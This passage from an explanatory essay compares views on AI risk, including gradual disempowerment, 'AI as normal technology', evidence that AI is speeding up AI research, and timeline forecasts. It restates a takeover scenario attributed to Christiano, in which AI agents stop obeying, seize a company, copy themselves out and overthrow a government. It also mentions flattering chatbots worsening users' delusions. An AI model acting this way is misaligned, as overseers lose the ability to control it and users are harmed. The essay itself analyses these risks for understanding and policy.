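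Young workers may be feeling the effects first. A Stanford study estimated that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than otherwise expected (reported in Faisal, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*). Larger effects may come later. Goldman thinks AI could displace one worker in eleven, and it found that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until recessions (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

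The figures rule out mass unemployment from AI in 2026 but are weak evidence about 2030, because wages hold steady or rise before they fall in both the bookkeeper example and Korinek and Suh's simulations. They also don't measure influence, since a company could keep all of its staff and still let AI make every important decision. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore also track AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how hard new laws are for people to understand.

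### Losing control well below superintelligence

Gradual disempowerment fits poorly with the usual idea of loss of control, in which AI systems escape human command, because each system may be obeying someone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines people as being in control when they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can have plentiful resources and still lack control, like a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook.

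On their account, control requires four things:

- the ability to set goals and to change them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- subordinates or subsystems whose goals agree well enough with the main one.

AI can damage any of these without wanting power or gaining it. For example, a town council would lose the second if AI wrote every road report the council received and nobody went out to look at the roads. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control to AI far below the level of superintelligence, and that this potential has long existed.

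That conclusion is convincing, partly because the definition is so broad. A badly run school has also lost some control in this sense, and it can usually recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. Dependence alone does not make it permanent, since people depend completely on the electricity grid but can still replace those who run it.

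### Could voters, owners or AI advisers stop it?

One objection is that voters could tax AI and share the proceeds. If a country produced $30 trillion a year and half of it went to the owners of AI, a 40 percent tax on that half could pay each of 250 million adults $24,000 a year. Pensioners already live on transfers and keep a great deal of political power, but their governments still need everyone else to work, and the officials and police who carry out the law expect to grow old themselves. The objection is strong for the early years, while people still have bargaining power they could use to secure lasting rights. Restrepo suggests treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing its returns. A share that people own may be harder to take away than a benefit that a government grants each year, though it would still depend on courts willing to protect it.

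Another objection is that people own AI systems, so if the systems obey their owners, the economy still serves human wishes, even if only those of a few people. This is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose influence, but it leaves most people without any. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes such an outcome as a tail risk (unlikely but very bad), in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Even the owners may not keep their influence for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Since the aristocrats lost power to other people, the example is better evidence that one elite could replace another than that no human would be in charge.

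The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds this assumption in all accounts of this kind. If progress stopped while people were still needed for many tasks, they would keep much of their influence. Stopping at full human level would protect their influence less, since falling prices alone could make AI systems cheaper than people almost everywhere.

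Well-aligned AI could help people notice that they are losing influence. It could tell a voter that a new law makes officials harder to remove, or tell a council that its road reports no longer match the condition of the roads. Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates that argue for people's interests, along with better forecasting tools. Noticing the problem would help most against the failures Christiano describes, which depend on people being deceived. It would help less against competition, because a company that understands the problem still loses customers if it alone refuses to automate. Companies and states would have to agree to hold back, and each would gain more by breaking the agreement as AI gets cheaper.

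## The view that AI can be managed like earlier technologies

Most of the dangers described so far grow as people and organisations hand more work to AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this handover to take decades, which would leave time to shape it. They made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

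Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so AI could be normal and still transform the world. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that they did not mean mundane or predictable. They picture a future in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025 but people and organisations still control it, and they think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* objects that automating most human work would be highly abnormal. That is a fair complaint about the title "AI as normal technology", but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how fast the change happens and who directs it.

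### Four stages with separate speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the wider economy into four stages. The examples and measures below come from Narayanan's slides for the World Bank.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find methods that make AI more capable | Large language models | Limited hardware, and a habit of crowding around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
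| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | An AI code editor | Costly errors, and knowledge that nobody has written down | Studies of how much a product helps professionals |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time it takes to learn and to change habits | Surveys |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and firms, customs and laws change to fit | Extreme personalisation | Reorganisation and regulation | Economic statistics |

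Electricity shows how long diffusion can take. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric dynamos were widespread but did little for productivity. Factories made large gains only after their owners rebuilt them around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Innovation is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because a company can put more cars on the road only after the previous round of driving has gone safely.

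Hospitals have similar reasons for caution. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet noticed the infection.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, faster research speeds up only invention, and even a sudden jump in AI's abilities would change the economy gradually. Events since 2025 mostly fit this view. AI went from struggling with research mathematics to proving the Riemann hypothesis, while US unemployment stayed near 4 percent. But less than two years of evidence is too little to show that the economic change will take decades.

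### Power, not intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think people and machines should be compared by their power, meaning their ability to change their environment, rather than by their intelligence. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have given them the power to alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they compare AI acting alone with people who use AI, and they expect those people to keep up at nearly everything that does not depend on speed.

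Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control as a two-step process in which AI systems gain power by becoming more capable, then use that power against people. Many writers on superintelligence think the first step is unavoidable, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may grow indefinitely, but they want to stop capable systems from gaining power. Their approach is directly relevant to Karnofsky's scenario, in which even a vast number of hostile AI copies can do little until they have their own servers, money and headquarters.

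Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods from older branches of engineering to having a person approve every action an AI system takes. That person tends to start approving actions without checking them, and a company whose reviewer does check each one loses business to a less careful rival. Under the methods they prefer, auditors test a system before and during use, circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set limit, and "least privilege" means giving it access only to what its task requires. An AI bookkeeper, for example, could prepare any payment but send only small ones, and the bank could hold each payment for a day so that someone could cancel it.

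They expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of oversight and of specifying what AI should do. Factory work changed in a similar way when machines took over the manual labour. In an interview quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan predicts that AI will do every task that people can specify precisely. People would keep the work between those tasks, such as figuring out what to do next.

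They also predict that market forces will do the most to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. This is the weakest part of their case. Employers have a commercial reason to keep human overseers who catch costly mistakes, but when overseers rarely find any, employers have a reason to dismiss them. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a danger even when AI makes few errors. Narayanan now seems to agree that the market is not enough. In his 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI were aligned, and that preventing it would take policy and politics.

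### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor centre their policy on resilience, a society's ability to absorb attacks and accidents and recover from them, because they doubt that anyone can foresee which harms AI will cause. They recommend many measures that would help however AI turns out, such as protecting the free press and whistleblowers, hiring technical experts into government, and requiring companies to report incidents. They also favour open-weight models and having several regulators instead of one. They admit that these two measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they want governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

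Like Toner, they oppose nonproliferation, partly because it leads most applications to run on the same few models, so one flaw exposes them all. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s for a similar reason, because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. A society that relied on keeping a model secret would also be badly prepared if someone stole it. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees have the access to study how to make them safe.

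They also don't expect much from training models to refuse harmful requests, because harm depends on context that a model often lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. Email filters and browser warnings can stop the theft whether a person or a model wrote the message. To prevent biological weapons attacks, they would focus on screening orders for materials and equipment.

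Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against existing bioterrorism will also work against terrorists who use AI. That is true of any single attack, but if AI also makes attacks more common, more of them will succeed. Resilience against pathogens would therefore require much stronger defences than today's, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that governments invest far too little in them.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, also answers the single-point argument by asking whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Having many independent models limits the damage from any one flaw, but it also means a government must act in more places when it needs to act fast.

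### Why races might be manageable

Companies often cut corners on safety when the harm falls on other people. American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat operators all did so until regulation made them pay for that harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow this pattern. They expect the competitive pressure to cut corners to differ by industry, and the rules to differ with it.

Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the market leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But a crash is easy to trace to the company that built the car. They concede that social media went worse because its harms are hard to trace and regulators were slow to respond. They expect some uses of AI to resemble it.

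On competition between countries, "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI products to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. A badly run reactor mostly harms the country that built it, so governments had no reason to race towards unsafe ones. But the essay explicitly excludes military AI, which is a large gap. A coup with obedient machines depends on military AI more than on anything else, and no sector regulator has authority over a defence ministry as one does over a car company. The military and civilian sectors are also hard to separate. As the AI Futures Project points out, the US military buys its best AI from companies such as OpenAI and Google, so fear of falling behind China could discourage the government from regulating them at all.

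### The view in 2026

In his July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. The 2025 guide had said the framework would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, so this is a concession. It is a small one, because he also explained why that possibility did not worry him much.

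He treats recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate achievements, none of which guarantees another. Self-improvement might soon make models much faster and more efficient, since a computer can measure both. But it would not shorten the clinical trials for a new medicine, which can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. He also thinks existing models are capable enough to transform the economy without any further invention, once people have spent perhaps two decades removing the other obstacles.

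Reliability is one obstacle. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The distinction between the two matters to an employer. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might succeed every time on 70 percent of tasks, which a company can then automate. Or it might fail at random 30 percent of the time on every task. If that agent did 20 jobs a day, about six would go wrong, and nobody would know in advance which ones.

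Another obstacle is that AI may speed up only part of a job. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, delivering it and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, an engineer would work 1.5 times as fast. He adds that the number of radiologists has grown, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that the profession would nearly disappear within five years.

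Narayanan was less persuasive about creativity. He said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, with a few possible exceptions in narrow fields. Four months later, Claude supplied a crucial idea for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He can reply that he expects AI to do best at work that can be checked, and that a computer can check a proof, but the exceptions now include one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

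In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor helped found the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a research organisation, to develop the view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence. They also plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, and report that in their first test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote.

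STABL's founders want to remove some of the obstacles as well as study them. If drug trials delay the benefits of AI, for example, they ask how to make trials faster. This is sensible, but it creates a tension within the view, because slow institutions also give society time to adapt. Reformers would have to speed up medicine without speeding up AI adoption where delay is useful, such as in armies.

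### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of their claims. Four of the disputes are mainly about facts: how fast AI spreads, how fast it can learn, whether it can far surpass people, and whether people can control it without aligning it. The other two, one about speculative risks and one about distant risks, are mostly about which side has the burden of proof.

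The group argues that AI spreads at the pace of its boldest users rather than its most careful ones. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but doctors can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures include anyone who has tried a product, regardless of what they use it for or how much. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on a given day.

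Better surveys could settle how much the average doctor uses AI, but the AI Futures Project is more concerned with AI companies, governments and armies, where it has the stronger argument. An AI company can use its own models for research as soon as they are ready, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt them. A coup or a biological attack also needs only a few adopters. Slow diffusion protects best against mass unemployment and gradual disempowerment, because these depend on what most organisations do.

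The group also doubts that learning has fixed speed limits. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed may only show that AI learned inefficiently. One reader of the reply objected that people may start with evolved skills of balance and movement, so their hours at the wheel understate their training. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the most important limits lie outside the AI system. This seems right for medicine but less convincing for software and mathematics, where AI can test its own work on a computer.

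The third dispute is over whether superintelligence makes sense as an idea. The AI Futures Project grants that intelligence is hard to define but says the same is true of size, since it is unclear whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. It also sees no reason why the best people today should be at the limit of possible ability. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never proposed a biological limit, since people become more capable as their tools improve. The two sides are partly answering different questions, because the AI Futures Project compares AI with people, while Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with people who have AI.

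### The forecasting and persuasion predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. One was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting political events such as elections. They think much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance, and that good forecasters have already removed most of the rest.

AI has since caught up. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines and had never been won by an AI, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a more direct test. On questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring,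 but 20 points a year before that.

A tie does not refute the prediction, and neither contest was only about politics. Later results will be more informative. The bots should level off close to the human score if skilled people are near the limit, and should soon pull ahead if the limit is much higher. Two seasons of near-equal scores fit the first possibility a little better, but they are too few to decide it.

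The 2025 guide makes the prediction harder to refute by letting the human team use AI too, because a team that copied the best bot would never do worse than the bot. A fairer test would be whether people can improve on the AI's forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that people can hardly improve on AI in chess.

The other prediction was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Acting against their own interests is an important condition because people can tell a researcher that a chatbot changed their mind without giving anything up. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others could give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without a chatbot persuading them. We can't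 infer much from either result about whether AI could persuade an engineer to sabotage a power station.

Experience outside the laboratory is mixed. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor note that fears of AI manipulating elections had not come true by 2025, but that "AI psychosis", in which flattering chatbots appear to worsen users' delusions, took most observers by surprise. If a chatbot can lead some people to harm themselves when nobody intended it, one designed to do so might be more effective. In a proper test, trained people and AI systems would try to persuade similar volunteers to make the same sacrifice.

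### Control, and who bears the burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, and that it might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak and did not pursue goals of its own. But the project compares a much more capable system to a hostile intelligence service, against which good passwords are not enough. Intelligence agencies also have to make sure their own staff are not spies, which is an alignment problem.

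This narrows the disagreement for a world without superintelligence but does not remove it. Like Karnofsky, the AI Futures Project would still worry about large numbers of AI copies no smarter than the brightest people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system has to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a dangerous one would fail early. The AI Futures Project offers xAI's chatbot, Grok, as a counterexample. In July 2025, an update led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" in public. xAI took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions. A chatbot on a social network has far less power than one running a bank, but the episode shows that companies sometimes skip the early tests.

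Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true probability might be zero and research could establish whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled whether it would. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative in this sense, but not nuclear war, whose probability reflects real randomness. They conclude that governments should pay for research into speculative risks but should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject.

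The AI Futures Project thinks the distinction fails, because forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more. The group also notes that in early 2020 some commentators considered a global COVID pandemic too speculative to worry about. It argues that being unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as if it were safe.

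Whether to wait for evidence before restricting AI depends on how the harm from a needless restriction compares with the harm from a late one, so no survey or experiment will settle it. Waiting is reasonable when the first failures are small enough to learn from, as with most faulty products, but it is a poor rule when people could not reverse the failure. The AI Futures Project is right that uncertainty alone does not justify waiting.

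The last dispute is about risks that may be decades away. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it futile to plan for whatever follows the world they describe, just as nobody at the start of the industrial revolution could have planned for computers. The AI Futures Project answers that people now regret how little earlier generations did about climate change and antibiotic resistance. It also criticizes them for giving no dates. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that detailed scenarios make sense only within their opponents' way of thinking, and that human choices could still lead to very different futures.

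The two camps agree on more than this exchange suggests. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of the AI Futures Project. Both groups accept that alignment remains unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They also call for transparency from developers, independent audits, and government capacity to detect recursive self-improvement that nobody is monitoring.

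The AI Futures Project and STABL's founders still disagree about slowing AI development. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world could prepare. STABL's founders would put the effort into institutions instead. Their plan depends on AI taking decades to spread, as they expect it to. If AI can soon do most AI research by itself, there may be only a few years for this work.

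## The view that the period before superintelligence will be short

The length of the period between human-level AI and superintelligence depends mainly on recursive self-improvement. People who expect AI to take over AI research soon think this period will last a few years at most, and perhaps only months. They think human-level AI matters mainly because it leads to superintelligence.

A short period would change which problems are most pressing. Wages would hardly have time to collapse if superintelligence arrived a year after the first AI that could do a bookkeeper's whole job. Model theft would matter more, because someone who stole a model that could do AI research could use it to build its successors.

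### Human-level AI as a doorway

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept that weaker AI could cause mass unemployment, wars, cyberattacks, new biological weapons and police states. These catastrophes might be unprecedented, but they think "humanity can probably survive them". They do not expect humanity to survive misaligned AI capable enough to disempower people permanently. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. Their proposed treaty would halt development before AI can automate AI research, because they fear that superintelligence would follow quickly.

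The ranking makes sense if the aim is to avoid extinction, because societies have recovered from wars and dictatorships, although by that standard a police state that lasted for centuries would count as survival.

MIRI has also argued that AI usually far surpasses people at a task very soon after it can do the task at all. Critics reply that this is often false. Chess programs, for example, played at amateur level in the 1960s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. A more cautious claim is that once machines can compete with professionals in a field, they usually surpass them within several years. That is a good reason to doubt that AI will stop at human level, but it doesn't show whether going from human level to superintelligence will take one year or ten.

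Some people go further and argue that AI progress will either stop, because of a natural limit or a deliberate choice, or lead to superintelligence that makes the world unrecognisable, with no stable outcome in between. They think it is a mistake to imagine AI transforming technology while elections, lobbying and farming carry on as before. They say that even AI that stalled at the level of a very able person would put almost everyone out of work.

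They are right that ordinary politics might not survive cheap artificial labour. But if AI stalled at human level, the world would still be in the period before superintelligence, however strange, and that period could last. To rule this out, they need a reason to think that AI will keep improving beyond that level.

### How progress could feed itself

The usual reason for expecting a short period is that better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of an AI and make each copy more skilled. If those copies do AI research, they find further improvements sooner, which again increases their number and skill. In most other fields, such as chemistry, a discovery does not produce more researchers.

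Against this, ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each new improvement takes more work than the last. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger:

time for the next round = time for the last round × (growth in work needed ÷ growth in research capacity)

A round is one large improvement, and research capacity is the number of AI researchers multiplied by how much each gets done. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the first round takes 12 months, and each round needs twice as much work as the one before. The table shows how many months each round would take.

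| Round | Capacity triples each round | Capacity doubles | Capacity grows 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 12 | 21 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 12 | 28 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 12 | 38 |

In this example, each round has to at least double research capacity to keep up with the growing difficulty. If each round triples capacity, the first five take about two and a half years, and all later rounds together would take less than five more months. In reality, the process would hit another limit first. If each round increases capacity by only half, AI keeps improving, but the first five rounds take almost ten years.

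A small change in the returns to research can therefore determine whether progress is sudden or slow. More chips would help in every case, but the factories that make them take years to build.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies already use their models heavily in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When code becomes easier to write, engineers also write code that would not previously have been worth the effort.

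The testing organisation METR tried to measure the effect on progress itself. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

- Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.
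- On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.
- METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

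Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also reported that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of progress is more impressive than it sounds. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

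1. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If each normally supplies half of the progress and compute grows as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing matter equally, doubling the pace of discovery with the same computing takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
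3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that AI must now be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, close to her guess. But her calculation also gives a reason to expect slower progress. If ten times as much labour only doubles the pace, computing power for experiments is already a serious limit, and further gains in labour will help less unless AI also learns to choose better experiments.

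Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

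Google DeepMind's account has been less consistent. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Yet on November 29 its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

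Both statements could be true. The News International's description of recursive self-improvement includes AI that helps scientists train and debug new models. That help might only have made up for ideas getting harder to find, without speeding up progress. The October report is better evidence about speed because it compares measurements over time, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview. METR's finding may also apply only to Anthropic.

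Kapoor and colleagues' test, in which reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote, gives less support to the idea of a rapid takeoff. It doesn't contradict METR, because agents that cannot complete a good paper can still speed up the people they work for. But it suggests that using AI to improve AI still depends on human researchers, who cannot be copied.

Progress has also sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI cautions that AI may not have improved as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A single new method can apparently raise the pace for a while, so one fast year at one company does not show that AI has started to speed up its own development.

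### How far apart the forecasts are

The AI Futures Project drew a bolder conclusion from METR's assessment. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold, which is roughly the result of counting 80 percent of the extra speed (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). It forecasts two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", which is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task, which is close to superintelligence.

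| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50 percent before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
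| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence, if developers do not slow down | About one in three within a year |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it comes this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it comes this century |

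Different definitions explain only part of the gap. AI might become an excellent AI researcher long before it could match good lawyers, managers and therapists, so the first two forecasts are compatible with the last two. But AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would come very close to meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's condition. Someone who gives such AI a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2028 therefore disagrees with the panel, whose median is more than 20 years later. The panel answered before METR's assessment appeared, and some members may have changed their minds since.

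The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a lot in one year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, which they later revised to 75 percent. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed. Less than three months later, they judged that AI's speedup of research was about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

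Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by November. Changing a forecast after such a surprise is reasonable, but the surprise also shows that the model was missing something. They tried several replacements. Extrapolating the recent rate of progress gives a superhuman AI researcher in the second half of 2027. Extending the productivity gains that researchers report gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives February 2027. These dates fall within about 18 months of each other, but most of the methods use data from Anthropic or METR's assessment of it, so a mistake in that data would affect several of them.

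In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the surprise was avoidable, because people inside the companies had been saying much the same thing for some time. He notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up in 2026. Insiders have better information, but they also work for companies that benefit when investors expect rapid progress.

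### Christiano's scenario for the next year

Christiano, who described a gradual loss of control in 2019, now also fears a very fast one. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought the risk would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke as a private citizen.

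In a lecture that month, he also said the risk of takeover within three years was high. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined takeover as a situation in which AI systems make the decisions that matter and anyone who tries to stop them, even a president, is as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

As Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises it, the scenario starts inside an AI company:

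1. The company's AI systems do more and more of its research, and improve quickly as a result.
2. A large group of agents working there stops following instructions and gains effective control of the company.
3. The agents copy themselves to computers outside it.
4. Billions of copies, by now superhuman, take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet.
5. They overthrow the US government.

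Christiano thinks all this could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months, though he stresses that the timing is very uncertain. The later steps resemble Karnofsky's scenario, except that each copy is much more capable than a person. Intervention is most useful at the second step, when the agents still run on the company's machines and may not yet be far above human level.

His figures also imply a judgement about alignment. Without a slowdown, he puts the chance of superintelligence at a third and the risk of takeover above 10 percent. If takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that superintelligence would lead to takeover more than 30 percent of the time. Someone could accept his dates and still reject his conclusion by being more optimistic about alignment.

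Christiano doubts that companies could easily slow down once they see a problem. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. If a company paused to make its AI safer, a rival state could steal the methods and continue. He thinks fixing the security would take months, possibly 6 to 12, which is as long as the whole period he is worried about. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their algorithms now.

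Constantin also reports that he changed his mind because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month and METR had found that progress at Anthropic had doubled. This is serious evidence, but it comes mainly from tasks whose answers are easy to check. A takeover would also depend on judging people, handling unfamiliar machines and recovering from surprises. Patel also asked why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Revenue may be lagging behind ability, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or benchmark gains may be worth less to customers than they appear.

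### Why progress might stall near human level

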